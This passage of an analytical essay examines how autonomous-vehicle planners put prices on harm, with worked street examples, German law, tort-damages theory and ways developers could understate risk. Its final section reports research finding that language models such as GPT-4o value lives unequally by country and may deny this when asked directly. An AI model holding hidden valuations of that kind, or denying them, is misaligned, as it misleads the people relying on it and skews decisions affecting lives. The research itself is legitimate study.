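A cap may seem to avoid putting a price on life, but the mathematics of constrained optimization can recover a price from it. The planner minimizes the ordinary cost C(*a*) while keeping the risk r(*a*) at or below R. Under fairly general conditions, the same choice also minimizes

C(*a*) + λ × (r(*a*) − R)

for some number λ, which mathematicians call a multiplier. If the planner would have stayed under the cap anyway, λ is zero. If the cap forces it to change its behaviour, the cap is binding and λ is usually positive. With C in dollars and r in expected deaths, λ is in dollars per death, the same unit as a harm price.

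Suppose the planner can choose any speed and slows until it just meets the cap. If slowing by the last kilometre per hour costs $6 a day and lowers the daily chance of a death by one in a million, λ is $6 million per death. Street A has only two speeds, so many values of λ lead to the same choice. A cap that forces the vehicles to slow there implies that λ is at least $4.5 million per death, the threshold at which slowing becomes worthwhile.

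The table shows that the implied price changes from street to street. It adds a steep hill, where slowing is expensive, and a quiet lane, where it is cheap. Each risk is the number of chances in 10,000 of a death that day.

| | Risk at full speed | Risk when slowed | Daily cost of slowing | Cost per death prevented | Cap of 1.5 | Uniform price of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street A | 2 | 1 | $450 | $4.5 million | Slow | Slow |
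| Steep hill | 2 | 1 | $4,500 | $45 million | Slow | Full speed |
| Quiet lane | 1.4 | 0.4 | $45 | $450,000 | Full speed | Slow |

Both rules prevent the same number of deaths. The cap costs $4,950 a day and the uniform price costs $495, because under the cap the planner takes the most expensive precaution and skips the cheapest.

An economist would call this waste. A defender of the cap can reply that a woman on the steep hill faces a high risk and should not lose her protection because her street is expensive to protect. That is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't justify driving fast in the quiet lane. A planner can use the same price everywhere and add a cap for unusually high risks, which would protect people in all three places. The Munich planner has this structure, although its developers never expressed its weights in money.

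A developer that adopts a cap also has to choose R. That choice implies a range of prices, which nobody sees until the planner meets a street where staying under the cap is expensive. Geisslinger and colleagues want society to choose the number. They point out that speed limits and rules on safe distances already set such thresholds implicitly. They suggest that the safety of human drivers could serve as a first guide, but expect people to demand considerably more from a machine.

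### How a parity rule can cost lives

Adding a risk-parity constraint to the wrong harm price can make people less safe. Suppose the operator still uses its legal exposure as the harm price, pays every award in full, and promises to treat the two streets equally.

| Where the vehicles slow | Daily cost | Expected damages saved | Net result | Allowed under parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither street | $0 | $0 | $0 | Yes |
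| Street A only | $450 | $200 | −$250 | No |
| Street B only | $450 | $600 | +$150 | No |
| Both streets | $900 | $800 | −$100 | Yes |

Without the rule, the planner slows on street B. With the rule, it must slow on both streets or neither. Slowing on both costs $900 and saves $800, so it slows on neither. This is levelling down, as happened with a uniform price at the mean award.

The results match because the multiplier on a parity rule raises the planner's price on the riskier street and lowers it by the same amount on the safer one. If that amount is μ, the prices become $2 million + μ on street A and $6 million − μ on street B, which always add up to $8 million. When μ is $2 million, both prices are $4 million, the mean award. The vehicles slow on both streets only if each price is above $4.5 million, which requires a total above $9 million. If the award on street B were $8 million,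 the total would be $10 million and the same parity rule would protect both streets.

The parity rule doubles the additional deaths, but the planner still counts a death on street A at $2 million. The rule only stops it from acting on the difference in valuations. Someone might accept the extra deaths for the sake of equal treatment, because an unequal policy insults the people it neglects, but that insult remains as long as the planner values their deaths unequally.

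A developer can prevent this by letting the parity rule lower risks but not raise them. The planner first finds its best action without parity and records the risk on each street. It then has to equalize the two risks without exceeding either recorded level. The only action left is to slow on both streets, which by the operator's own accounting leaves it $250 a day worse off than slowing on street B alone. Starting from a uniform price of $5 million also works, because the planner then slows on both streets before any parity rule applies.

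The Munich formula can level down too. Suppose one path exposes two people to risks of 1 and 3 in a million, and another exposes each of them to a risk of 3.5 in a million. If the formula gives equal weight to the average risk and the gap between the two risks, and everything else is the same, the unequal path scores 2 + 2 = 4 and the equal path scores 3.5 + 0 = 3.5. The planner chooses the equal path because its score is lower, even though it is worse for both people.

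The cause is the weight on equality. With *n* people present, raising the safest person's risk by one unit adds w_B/*n* to the cost through the average and removes 2w_E/*n* by narrowing the gaps in risk. If w_E is more than half of w_B, endangering that person lowers the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues gave all the principles equal weight in their simulations, which put w_E above that limit. The problem does not seem to have dominated their results, since every group faced less risk than under the planner that ignored risk. A developer can prevent the problem by keeping w_E at or below half of w_B.

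### Equal risk per what

A parity rule must also specify whose risks it compares. The Munich planner compares people who are near the car at the same moment. On street A those people are mostly neighbours, and the planner may expose them all to equally high risk without ever comparing them with people on street B.

To compare the streets, the developer has to measure risk over a longer period, and the result depends on what the developer divides that risk by. Suppose each street has 1,000 residents and the planner slows only on street B. The operator's vehicles drive along street A 400 times a day and along street B, which is longer, 100 times a day. Residents of street A spend an hour a day outside on their street, perhaps because fewer of them own cars, and residents of street B spend half an hour.

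| Chance of a death, in 10 million | Street A | Street B |
|---|---|---|
| Per resident per day | 2 | 1 |
| Per vehicle trip along the street | 5 | 10 |
| Per hour a resident spends outside | 2 | 2 |

The operator can use the same facts to report that street A bears twice as much risk as street B, half as much, or an equal amount.

Risk per trip is the easiest figure for an engineer to control, because it describes how the vehicle drives. But it doesn't reflect the operator's decision to send four times as many vehicles down street A, and neither does a cap on risk per manoeuvre. Every trip on street A would satisfy a limit of one in a million, yet the trips add up to 2 deaths in 10,000 days.

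Risk per hour outside adjusts for how long people are exposed, which is reasonable if they walk by choice. If they walk because they cannot afford a car, the adjustment hides their extra danger. Risk per resident includes that danger, but this measure also falls if residents stay indoors because they are afraid of the traffic.

The complaint about street A is that its residents are more likely to die because their deaths cost less. Risk per resident comes closest to measuring whether they are more likely to die, so it is the best measure for finding a problem, but it cannot show the cause. An auditor has to compare the planner's behaviour on physically similar streets to find out whether it values the residents differently, as in the simulated test of a learned planner's price. A developer could reasonably use risk per resident as a warning sign and the matched comparison to decide whether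 the planner is at fault.

A rule that equalizes average risk between rich and poor residents permits one very dangerous corner in a poor neighbourhood if the other corners are safe enough. Adding a cap on the risk at any single corner prevents this. The developer must estimate the risks, because deaths on a single street are too rare to measure them directly, and the estimates will be wrong if the car's sensors detect some groups less reliably than others.

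### Germany's ban on weighing people

German law bans the use of personal characteristics. According to the law firm Luther's *Special Newsletter Autonomous Driving* (2021), Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving took effect on 28 July 2021 and allows driverless vehicles in defined operating areas. The technical requirements are in section 1e of the Road Traffic Act (Gesetze im Internet, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909).

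Section 1e requires every such vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If every option would harm a legally protected interest, the system must consider the importance of each interest and give human life the highest priority. If every option would endanger a human life, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

In the earlier example with two teenagers and a high-earning passenger, a planner that minimized liability hit the teenagers because their awards were smaller. Section 1e forbids that reasoning, but it does not clearly stop the car from considering how many people are in each group, since that number is not a characteristic of any individual.

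The ban would not help on street A because it applies only when danger to life is unavoidable, and the operator can avoid much of the danger there by slowing down. The general duty to prevent and reduce damage covers everyday driving, but section 1e does not specify how much time an operator must give up to meet it. The record-keeping rules also concentrate on unusual events rather than ordinary passes along street A at full speed. The vehicle's keeper must store data such as position and speed when the vehicle is in a near-accident, swerves unexpectedly, malfunctions or needs its human supervisor to intervene.

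German law still sets damages individually. Under the same act, the keeper of a vehicle owes compensation for a death or injury without proof of fault, except in cases of force majeure. An injured person receives compensation for lost earning capacity. If the victim dies, the people they had a legal duty to support receive compensation for the lost support, normally as a regular pension, and close relatives can also claim a sum for grief. A surgeon's family will therefore usually receive more than a cleaner's.

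German law thus separates compensation from planning, though only in a narrow case. In an unavoidable emergency, the planner must disregard differences between people that still affect how much the vehicle's keeper owes. Legislators achieved this without equalizing awards or having the state pay part of them. They also did not set a price on harm, so Germany offers no evidence on how a uniform price would work in ordinary traffic.

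The act's cap on liability is also a reason not to let planners copy liability. The keeper's total liability for deaths and injuries in one accident is limited to €10 million when the vehicle was driving itself, with a higher limit for operators that carry many paying passengers. If an accident kills five pedestrians whose families can each claim €2 million, the keeper owes €10 million. A sixth such death would not raise that total, so each family would get less. Families may be able to claim more under other laws, but a planner that counted only this liability would give the sixth death no weight.

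The Bundestag's bill *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) added another way for vehicles to be allowed on the road, by accepting those approved under EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles. The Bundestag passed it on 26 March 2026, according to the Bundesrat's *Fünftes Gesetz zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026), and left the ban in section 1e unchanged. The EU regulation has nearly the same ban, which also applies when danger to life is unavoidable. It adds that a vehicle may not put its occupants' lives ahead of the lives of people outside it.

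German authorities have one power that could affect street A. They approve the area in which a driverless vehicle may operate and can attach conditions, so an authority could ask how a fleet spreads risk across the streets before letting it in. *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association Bitkom, asks that adding neighbouring streets should not require a new approval each time if the vehicle's use and safety concept stay the same. That would save operators a good deal of paperwork, but authorities would lose an opportunity to compare the new streets with the old ones.

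Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is concerned with overall safety. It requires ministers to write safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and the roads safer as a result. A United Nations framework from 2019, which Geisslinger and colleagues quote, says that an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". Standards like these can cap risk, but they don't limit the difference between two streets that are both under the cap. If careful human drivers would cause 3 deaths in 10,000 days on each street, an operator that slows only on street B is safer than they are on both, with 2 deaths on street A and 1 on street B.

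## What deterrence loses when the price ignores individual damages

A uniform price and a ban on personal characteristics both stop the planner from acting on the difference between a $2 million award and a $6 million one. Defenders of legal exposure think this difference is useful information. If a death on street B really causes three times the loss of a death on street A, a planner that ignores this will be too careful on one street or too careless on the other. The dispute is about deterrence calibration, or how closely the incentive to take care tracks the size of the harm.

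### When accurate damages change behaviour

In *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, Kaplow and Shavell (1996) asked what society gains from the effort courts put into measuring each victim's losses. They found that accurate awards lead people to match their precautions to the harm they are likely to cause, but only to the extent that people know how much harm that is when they choose their precautions.

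Kaplow, in *Information and the aim of adjudication*, explains the argument by comparing two courts. One awards the average loss for a type of injury, and the other spends more to find the victim's exact loss. Suppose a driver is equally likely to hit either victim from the original example. The first court would charge him $4 million for a death, and the second would charge him $2 million or $6 million with equal probability. He expects to pay $4 million either way, so he drives the same way. For deterrence, the money spent on accuracy is wasted, though the family may still need an accurate award. Kaplow's own example is careless driving, because a driver can't foresee who will be hurt or how the injury will affect that person's life.

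The accuracy of awards matters when the injurer can predict the individual loss. If a driver knows which victim he is endangering, exact awards make him more careful around the high earner and less careful around the low earner. Kaplow counts both changes as gains because he assumes the award equals the harm.

An injurer can often pay to find out more, but Kaplow points out that only people whose decision the information might change will do so. The table applies this to an operator assumed to pay every award in full. The operator knows the average award across streets A and B but would have to buy data to tell the streets apart.

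| Daily cost of slowing on each street | Knows only the average | Knows each street's award | Daily value of the data to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | Slows on both | Slows on both | $0 |
| $300 | Slows on both | Slows on B only | $100 |
| $450 | Slows on neither | Slows on B only | $150 |
| $700 | Slows on neither | Slows on neither | $0 |

At $450 a day, the operator uses the data to protect the people on street B. At $300 a day, it uses the data to stop protecting the people on street A, whom it had kept safe only because it could not tell them apart from the people on street B.

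Kaplow and Shavell add that accurate damages encourage uninformed injurers to learn about risks before they act. That is usually good, as when a factory finds out how poisonous its solvent is. But the operator in the table already knows how dangerous its vehicles are, and the data it would buy are about what the residents earn.

### What a planner could know that a driver could not

Porat (2011), in *Misalignments in Tort Law*, gives practical reasons why people rarely adjust their care to a victim's income. Most injurers cannot tell in advance whether a victim will be rich or poor, though he lists some who often can, including employers, polluters and doctors. Even those who can tell may find their precautions "sticky", or hard to vary from one person to the next. Porat thinks it unrealistic to expect drivers to change precautions from street to street, or doctors in a public hospital to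 treat each patient according to income.

A planner could join that list. It can store a different speed for every block and switch between them easily. Many countries publish average incomes by neighbourhood. A camera may show whether a pedestrian is a child or an old man with a stick, and an operator that also holds customer accounts or phone locations might identify some people nearby. Privacy law may forbid the more intrusive of these methods, and none of the published planners described earlier uses income. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well a planner could predict an award.

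The planner would not have to predict very well. Suppose a quarter of the pedestrians on each street live on the other one. The expected award for a death is then $3 million on street A and $5 million on street B, so slowing is worth $300 a day on A and $500 a day on B. If slowing costs $450 a day, the planner still slows only on street B.

Individualized damages have probably had little effect on how people drive, because drivers knew so little about whom they might hit that they in effect faced a uniform price for harm. If AI planners can predict whom they might hit, the same damages rules will start to affect who gets hurt, even though no legislature has changed them.

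### Courts that measure harm in two ways

Porat writes mainly about what he calls misalignment in negligence law, where a court uses one measure of harm to decide how careful someone should have been and another to decide what they owe. In his leading example, John drives at 30 miles an hour through a rich neighbourhood and hits a pedestrian. The next day he does the same in a poor one. Driving slightly more slowly would have prevented both accidents. If a court measured the harm by lost income, it could find John negligent only in the first accident.

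Porat found no decision based on this reasoning. Courts require the same care everywhere, then award higher damages to high earners. This protects street A's residents better than a standard of care based on the victim's own award, which would require no care from the operator there, but it still protects them poorly.

In Porat's example, the expected harm is 15 for a rich victim and 5 for a poor one, and the court requires any precaution costing up to 10. Near rich victims, drivers spend up to 10 but no more, because meeting the standard frees them from liability. Near poor victims, they spend no more than 5, because paying the damages is cheaper than complying. If courts sometimes make mistakes, drivers may spend more than 10 near rich victims to be safe from liability, but they still won't spend more than 5 near poor ones.

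The operator on street A would reason the same way. Suppose slowing costs $300 a day and the court measures harm by the mean award of $4 million, which makes slowing worth $400 a day. The operator is then negligent if it drives at full speed on either street. It slows down on street B, where driving at full speed would cost it $600 a day in expected damages. On street A it expects damages of only $200 a day, so it breaks the rule and pays them. If it could adjust its speed more finely, it would slow a little on street A, until slowing further cost more than it saved in damages.

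Porat suspects that the law's mixture is a compromise between economic thinking, which favours more protection for high earners, and a concern for fair distribution, which favours equal protection. But he notes in a footnote that the compromise doesn't help poor victims, because drivers spend 5 on protecting them whether the standard is 5 or 10. The compromise only reduces what drivers spend on protecting rich victims, from 15 to 10.

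Porat would remove the mismatch by making both the standard and the damages depend on income, or by making neither depend on it. Internal decoupling takes neither approach, so it at first seems to recreate the mismatch he criticizes.

Despite the resemblance, the effect is different. In Porat's account, unequal damages reduce care because the driver compares the cost of a precaution with what he expects to pay. A planner with a uniform price does not make that comparison. With the price set at $5 million, it slows on both streets at a cost of $300 a day and meets the court's standard on both. The mismatch appears only in the operator's accounts, where the operator spends $300 on street A to save $200 in damages.

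Because internal decoupling doesn't change victims' awards, it also avoids the incentive problem that equal damages can create. Porat acknowledges that a low earner who would receive more than she thinks her injury is worth might become careless, while a high earner who expects too little might become too cautious.

Another objection is based on corrective justice, the principle that someone who wrongs another should repair the resulting loss. Porat argues that this principle requires the same measure of harm for judging conduct and setting compensation, because the injurer owes compensation for the same risk that made his conduct wrong. A critic could answer that everyone has the same right not to be run over, even though the resulting loss differs from person to person. Porat replies that rights can depend on how much is at stake, since a person might have a right against severe bodily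 impacts but not against trivial ones.

That reply supports considering the severity of an injury, but it does not show that income should matter, because a broken spine is a severe injury for both a cleaner and a surgeon. The critic's position is therefore stronger on this point, and it allows equal care with unequal compensation.

Other scholars reject Porat's framework more broadly. Geistfeld (2011), in *The Principle of Misalignment*, holds that misalignment is the governing principle of tort law. According to Porat, Geistfeld's main example is that people must take care not to kill, yet most states award nothing for the lost enjoyment of life. Porat accepts the example but cannot see how a mismatch could be a principle. *Mistakes, Misunderstandings, and Misalignments* (2012) doubts that Porat's article helps anyone understand tort law, but leaves its economics for others to judge. Neither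 reply gives a reason for a planner to use damage awards as its price on harm.

### Separating severity from income

Awards differ between victims for several reasons, and a uniform price ignores only some of them. A planner with a price for each grade of injury still treats a death as far worse than a broken arm. It also accounts for frailty through the probabilities in its score, because a frail person is more likely to die in the same collision.

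Suppose a slow collision would kill a young adult 1 percent of the time and an elderly woman 5 percent of the time, and would otherwise cause a serious injury. At the earlier prices of $10 million for a death and $808,000 for a serious injury, the expected cost is about $900,000 for the young adult and $1.27 million for the elderly woman. The planner gives about 40 percent more weight to avoiding a collision with her, as it should if she is more likely to die.

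Individualized damages could have the opposite effect. If she has retired, she has no earnings to lose, and on the figures used earlier her family would receive $750,000 for her death, compared with $2 million for the first victim. A planner that set its prices equal to these awards might then give more room to the person more likely to survive.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument supports using information about severity and frailty, because a planner can predict both to some extent and both change the physical harm. A uniform price per injury keeps that information but leaves out differences in earnings and some differences in how an injury affects a particular life, such as what losing a finger means for a pianist, which a planner could hardly ever predict.

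Earnings are also expensive for courts to measure. In Kaplow's example, a court learns quickly that a middle-aged person has lost a limb, but may need medical and occupational experts to work out the lost wages. Kaplow and Shavell warn that the two sides often spend more on proving damages than the accuracy is worth to society, because each can gain money from the other.

### What earnings measure

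Porat considers two arguments that a high earner's life has a greater social value, and rejects both. One is that rich people will pay more to avoid a risk of death. He and the economist Avraham Tabbach answer that much of the difference comes from wanting to stay alive to enjoy their wealth, which society does not lose when they die because somebody else then enjoys it. Without this motive, they argue, rich and poor would pay the same to reduce a risk of death, all else being equal. They do not extend this conclusion to injuries that people survive.

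Porat then says that if wealth is irrelevant to the value of a life, income must be too. This step is weaker, because a house passes to the owner's heirs when she dies, but the salary she would have earned next year does not.

One argument for counting a victim's future salary is that income reflects productivity, and productivity benefits society. When a surgeon dies, her family loses her support and the state loses her taxes. A uniform price ignores how these losses differ between people.

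But pay is a poor measure of what a person contributes. It leaves out unpaid care for children and parents, and it can be low because of discrimination. Porat cites a critic who makes a similar point about artists whose influence isn't counted in national output. Lost earnings also overstate the loss to everyone else, because the victim would have spent much of the money on herself.

To see how much of the gap remains after that correction, suppose 40 percent of each victim's earnings would have gone to other people through taxes and family support. Those people then lose $500,000 when the first victim dies and $2.1 million when the second does. If the planner counts $10 million for the life itself and adds these sums, its prices are $10.5 million and $12.1 million. The higher price is only 1.15 times the lower, although the larger award is three times the smaller. The true gap between the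 prices is probably even smaller if the $10 million comes from the VSL, which already includes part of the lost earnings.

Ignoring that difference would cost little. A uniform price of $11.3 million, halfway between the two, leads to a wrong decision only when slowing costs between $1,050 and $1,210 a day, and the mistake never costs more than $80 a day on either street. A planner that copied the $2 million award would drive at full speed on street A when slowing cost $450 a day and was worth $1,050, and lose $600 a day.

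These figures depend on valuing the life itself at $10 million. Someone who thinks the award measures the full harm will reach the opposite result. On that view, a uniform price of $5 million wastes $250 a day on street A.

There is some evidence against that view. In *Hand Rule Damages for Incompensable Losses* (2003), Cooter proposes inferring damages from the precautions a reasonable person takes, much as economists derive the value of a statistical life from wages. He reports that this method would produce damages several times the American average for deaths in car accidents.

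Porat concludes that the value of a life is a choice for society, and that valuing all lives equally need not be inefficient. The case for a uniform price therefore depends partly on a moral judgment. But if the life itself is valued at several million dollars, adjusting the planner's price for income brings little benefit.

### When the price is too high

Setting a uniform price at the wrong level can cause larger errors than making the price uniform. Suppose the vehicles have already slowed, and a further precaution costing $1,200 a day would prevent another death every 10,000 days. That is $12 million per death averted, so a planner with a harm price of $10 million rejects the precaution and one with a price of $15 million accepts it. Accepting wastes $200 a day if preventing a death is worth $10 million, and rejecting loses $300 a day if it is worth $15 million.

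A developer therefore can't treat a very high price as the safe choice. On a hundred streets, the precaution would cost about $44 million a year and prevent between three and four deaths. The same money could prevent nearly ten if it were spent on measures that cost $4.5 million per death prevented. The comparison is a little unfair, since an operator that saves $44 million probably won't spend it on road safety. But customers who pay higher delivery charges also have less to spend on their own health and safety.

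A planner that copies legal exposure can also be too cautious. Polinsky and Rubinfeld (1986), in *The Welfare Implications of Costly Litigation in the Theory of Liability*, show how expensive lawsuits can cause this. In their model, care reduces the size of each victim's loss, and victims sue only if their damages exceed their legal costs. Suppose a firm's accident would cost a victim $1,000 and suing would cost her $900. By spending $150 on care, the firm could reduce her loss to $890. This prevents only $110 of harm, but she no longer has any reason to sue, so the firm spends $150 to avoid paying $1,000. A planner that used the actual loss as its harm price would not spend the $150.

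Too high a price can also cause deaths by keeping a safer system off the road. Suppose, as before, that human drivers would cause 3 deaths in 10,000 days on each street, and that automated vehicles cause 2 at full speed and 1 when they slow. Slowing raises delivery charges, so some customers return to human-driven vans. If risk is proportional to traffic, slowing saves lives only if fewer than half the deliveries go back to human drivers.

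The margin is much narrower for expensive precautions with small benefits. Suppose another measure reduces the risk from 1 to 0.8 in 10,000 and costs $300 a day, or $15 million per death averted. Total deaths rise if it shifts more than about 9 percent of deliveries back to human drivers.

A very high harm price can also delay safer vehicles. Replacing human-driven vans on a hundred streets with automated vehicles that slow down would prevent about seven deaths a year. If the developer postpones its launch for a year because that price makes the service unprofitable, those deaths are not prevented.

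The planner cannot correct this error itself, because its score compares the actions open to one vehicle and leaves out the human driver who would take over the delivery. The developer has to compare the vehicle with that driver separately when it decides where and when to operate. It also has to check what the vehicles are replacing. If automated delivery is so cheap that people order many things they would otherwise have collected on foot, some of the vehicle trips are new, and discouraging them may save lives.

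### Evidence that would narrow the dispute

Insurers could test whether planners can predict individual damages. They have records of what they paid and where each accident happened, so they could measure how much of the variation in payments a planner could have predicted from location and sensor data. If it could have predicted very little, Kaplow and Shavell's argument implies that average damages would guide the planner just as well, and a uniform price at the right level would lose almost no deterrence. If location alone predicts a good deal of the variation, income-based awards will affect how planners drive.

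The danger of losing customers to higher charges depends on how many leave and on how often the vehicles they switch to crash. An operator could measure how many leave by introducing slower driving in some districts before others. The comparison would have to allow for differences in traffic and population density, which Porat notes can also affect how carefully people drive in rich and poor neighbourhoods.

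Developers could also find out how much the exact price matters by replaying recorded drives in simulation with harm prices of $5 million, $10 million and $15 million and counting the decisions that change. If nearly every precaution costs less than $5 million or more than $15 million per death averted, the choice between those prices will hardly affect how the vehicles drive. If many precautions cost about $12 million per death averted, as in the example above, developers need a much better estimate of what preventing a death is worth.

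## Who can manipulate the numbers

Replaying drives at harm prices of $5 million, $10 million and $15 million tests only the price. The planner multiplies that price by an estimate of risk, and the developer supplies both numbers. Each day, slowing down on street A costs $450 and lowers the chance of a death by 10 in 100,000, which is worth $1,000 at a harm price of $10 million. If the developer's software understates the reduction as 4.4 in 100,000, slowing down appears to be worth only $440, so the vehicles drive at full speed. The developer can still truthfully say that it values every life at $10 million.

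### Understating the risk

A developer has a reason to manipulate the numbers whenever its harm price is higher than what the operator will owe. On street A, if the estimate leads the planner to skip the precaution, the operator avoids a net loss of $250 a day. The temptation is probably greatest where the developer adopted the price to satisfy a regulator or a city council. But even when the developer is sincere, its engineers have delivery times to meet, which gives them a reason to manipulate the numbers.

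A team can lower its risk estimates without falsifying anything. Deaths are so rare that several risk models will fit the same records about equally well, and the team can pick the one with the lowest estimates. It can also count near misses as proof that the vehicles avoid collisions, though another team would read them as a warning.

The higher the price, the more the reduction in risk must be understated before the vehicles no longer slow down on street A. The understatement needed is just over 10 percent at a uniform price of $5 million, 55 percent at $10 million, and 68 percent at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million.

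Rounding small risks down to zero can make any price on harm ineffective. The vehicles drive along street A 400 times a day, so on each trip the risk of a death is 5 in 10 million at full speed and 2.5 in 10 million when they slow down. If the software treats every risk below one in a million as zero, perhaps to suppress sensor noise, both speeds count as equally safe and the price gives the planner no reason to slow the vehicles down.

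### Changing what the price applies to

A developer can lower the price of harm without changing the risk estimates by grading predicted injuries as less severe. On the 2009 schedule, with a death priced at $10 million, a critical injury costs about $6.7 million and a severe one about $2 million, so grading a critical injury as severe cuts its price by 70 percent. With a smooth curve, like the one in the Munich planner, a developer gains less by slightly understating an injury's severity, but could still shift the whole curve.

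The planner's sum also has to cover the right people. If it includes only those a delivery van itself might hit, it leaves out a cyclist who swerves to avoid the van and falls in front of a lorry. Adding people can also distort the sum. The Munich formula averages risk over everyone present, so a developer could lower the average by widening the area to include bystanders who face no danger.

Planners look only a limited time ahead. Suppose overtaking a cyclist is safe for three seconds but dangerous in the fourth, when the car has to pull back in before an oncoming van. A planner with a three-second horizon leaves that danger out of its decision to overtake. The developer's records also have a time limit. If they count only deaths within 30 days of a crash, someone who dies in the sixth week is still recorded as injured.

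Finally, a business rule outside the planner can bring legal exposure back. Suppose the vehicles slow down on both streets, but the operator's dispatch software chooses routes partly by expected claims and doubles the traffic on street A to 800 trips a day. If risk rises in proportion to traffic, the chance of a death there returns to 2 in 10,000 a day, the same as when the vehicles drove at full speed, even though every vehicle still uses the uniform price.

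### How exposed each rule is

The table compares the four rules on each of these routes.

| Route | Uniform price | Floor price | Risk-parity constraint | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understating risk | Exposed, less so at a high price | Exposed, especially with a low floor | Exposed if the estimate for the riskier street falls further | Little to gain |
| Downgrading injuries | Exposed | Exposed while the floor sets the price | Exposed only if the rule weighs injuries by severity | Little to gain, since courts examine the actual injury |
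| Leaving people out | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Little to gain, since those people can still sue |
| Looking too short a time ahead | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Little to gain |
| Separate business rule | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed unless the rule covers the whole fleet | Nothing to restore |

Legal exposure is the hardest price to manipulate because the operator's bill depends on the people its vehicles actually hurt. An operator that feeds its own planner low risk estimates will pay more in damages than it expected, so it has good reason to keep the estimates accurate. This is an advantage of the position Casey defends. But even with accurate estimates, a planner that prices a death at $2 million still sends the vehicles down street A at full speed.

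Operators can also lower their exposure without changing the planner. They can put the fleet in a subsidiary with few assets, or have customers sign away their right to sue. Claimants have the opposite incentive and may exaggerate their losses.

A parity rule gives developers another way to manipulate the numbers because it depends on a comparison. Suppose the vehicles slow only on street B, so the daily risk is 2 in 10,000 on street A and 1 in 10,000 on street B, and the rule allows a gap of 0.5 in 10,000. The operator can pass without changing any trips by reporting the risk on street A as 1.44 in 10,000, which reduces the reported gap to 0.44. It might also pass by choosing a convenient measure, such as risk per trip.

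All three alternatives to legal exposure therefore need someone other than the developer to check the risk estimates. Publishing the harm price is easy but proves very little by itself.

### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

People outside the company can also take advantage of a cautious planner. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to study who yields when a pedestrian wants to cross in front of a car. The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield and the worst outcome comes when neither does.

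In Millard-Ball's model, a pedestrian waits when the car has a human driver but walks out in front of a self-driving car, which stops. He explains in UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that the pedestrian knows the self-driving car has no drunk or distracted driver and will follow the law.

A small difference in reliability could change whether a pedestrian steps out in front of a car. Suppose, using invented figures, that crossing immediately saves her 10 cents' worth of time and that she would count being hit as a loss of $5 million. If one driver in a million fails to stop, stepping out has an expected cost of $5, so she waits. If one automated car in 100 million fails to stop, the expected cost is 5 cents, so she crosses.

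In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, Millard-Ball (2016) imagines the result in 2050, with Manhattan, San Francisco and even downtown Phoenix gridlocked. According to UC Santa Cruz, he also thinks self-driving cars could encourage neighbourhoods designed around walking, although their disadvantage in the game of chicken may slow their adoption.

The model assumes that pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports his point that people may hesitate while automated and human-driven cars share the road. That uncertainty protects an automated car that looks like any other, but gives little protection to a robotaxi that people can recognize by the sensors on its roof.

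In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco exploited robotaxis' caution by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, which immobilized them. But this doesn't show that ordinary people have changed how they cross the road. Operators could test Millard-Ball's prediction by using their own recordings to measure whether pedestrians step out in front of driverless cars more often than in front of human-driven ones, and whether the difference grows as a neighbourhood gets used to driverless cars.

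A uniform price adds little to this problem. Once someone is in the road, braking costs a few cents, while failing to brake might have a one-in-two chance of killing her. Even at a harm price of $600,000, the expected harm is $300,000, so the car stops at any price considered so far. The exception is a planner that copies legal exposure under contributory negligence, because it puts no price on harm to a careless pedestrian. Pedestrians who knew this would stay on the kerb, but small children would not know it and would still run into the road.

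The price matters more before anyone steps out, when the planner decides how early to slow for a person standing at the kerb. Suppose residents of street A learn to walk out in front of slow vehicles, and the extra stops raise the cost of slowing from $450 to $1,100 a day. A planner with a price of $10 million will then go back to full speed, unless its risk estimates account for the residents' new habits. A cap on risk doesn't depend on cost, so the vehicles would keep slowing and the operator would bear the delay. Part of that delay benefits residents, who wait less to cross their street.

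### Valuations that nobody entered

A planner can also end up with unequal prices that nobody chose, for instance when a language model judges recorded drives or retunes the planner's costs. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tried to measure how language models value different lives.

They gave each model pairs of outcomes, such as saving certain numbers of people from two countries, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only A or B. The researchers asked each question in both orders, since some models favour one letter whatever it stands for, and used the answers to estimate a utility for each outcome. In their statistical model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ, so the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

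P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. When the averages are equal, the probability is one half. For *N* lives from country *X*, the researchers then fitted the curve

U(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

with separate values of *a* and *b* for each country. An exchange rate comes from finding how many lives from each country have the same utility.

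By this method, GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

Because the curves are logarithmic, these ratios are sensitive to the slope. If two countries have the same slope *a* and their curves differ in height by 0.69, the exchange rate is e^(0.69/*a*), which is about 2 when the slope is 1 and about 10 when it is 0.3. When the slope is shallow, the curve changes little between one life and several, so even a mild preference between countries produces a large exchange rate.

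*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenged the finding by letting GPT-4o decline to choose. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, GPT-4o chose "No preference" for every pair of the 11 countries. Without the midpoint, the unequal values returned. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 language models and found that, when the format allowed neutral answers, between 48.2 and 100 percent of a model's answers about its stated preferences were neutral, depending on the model.

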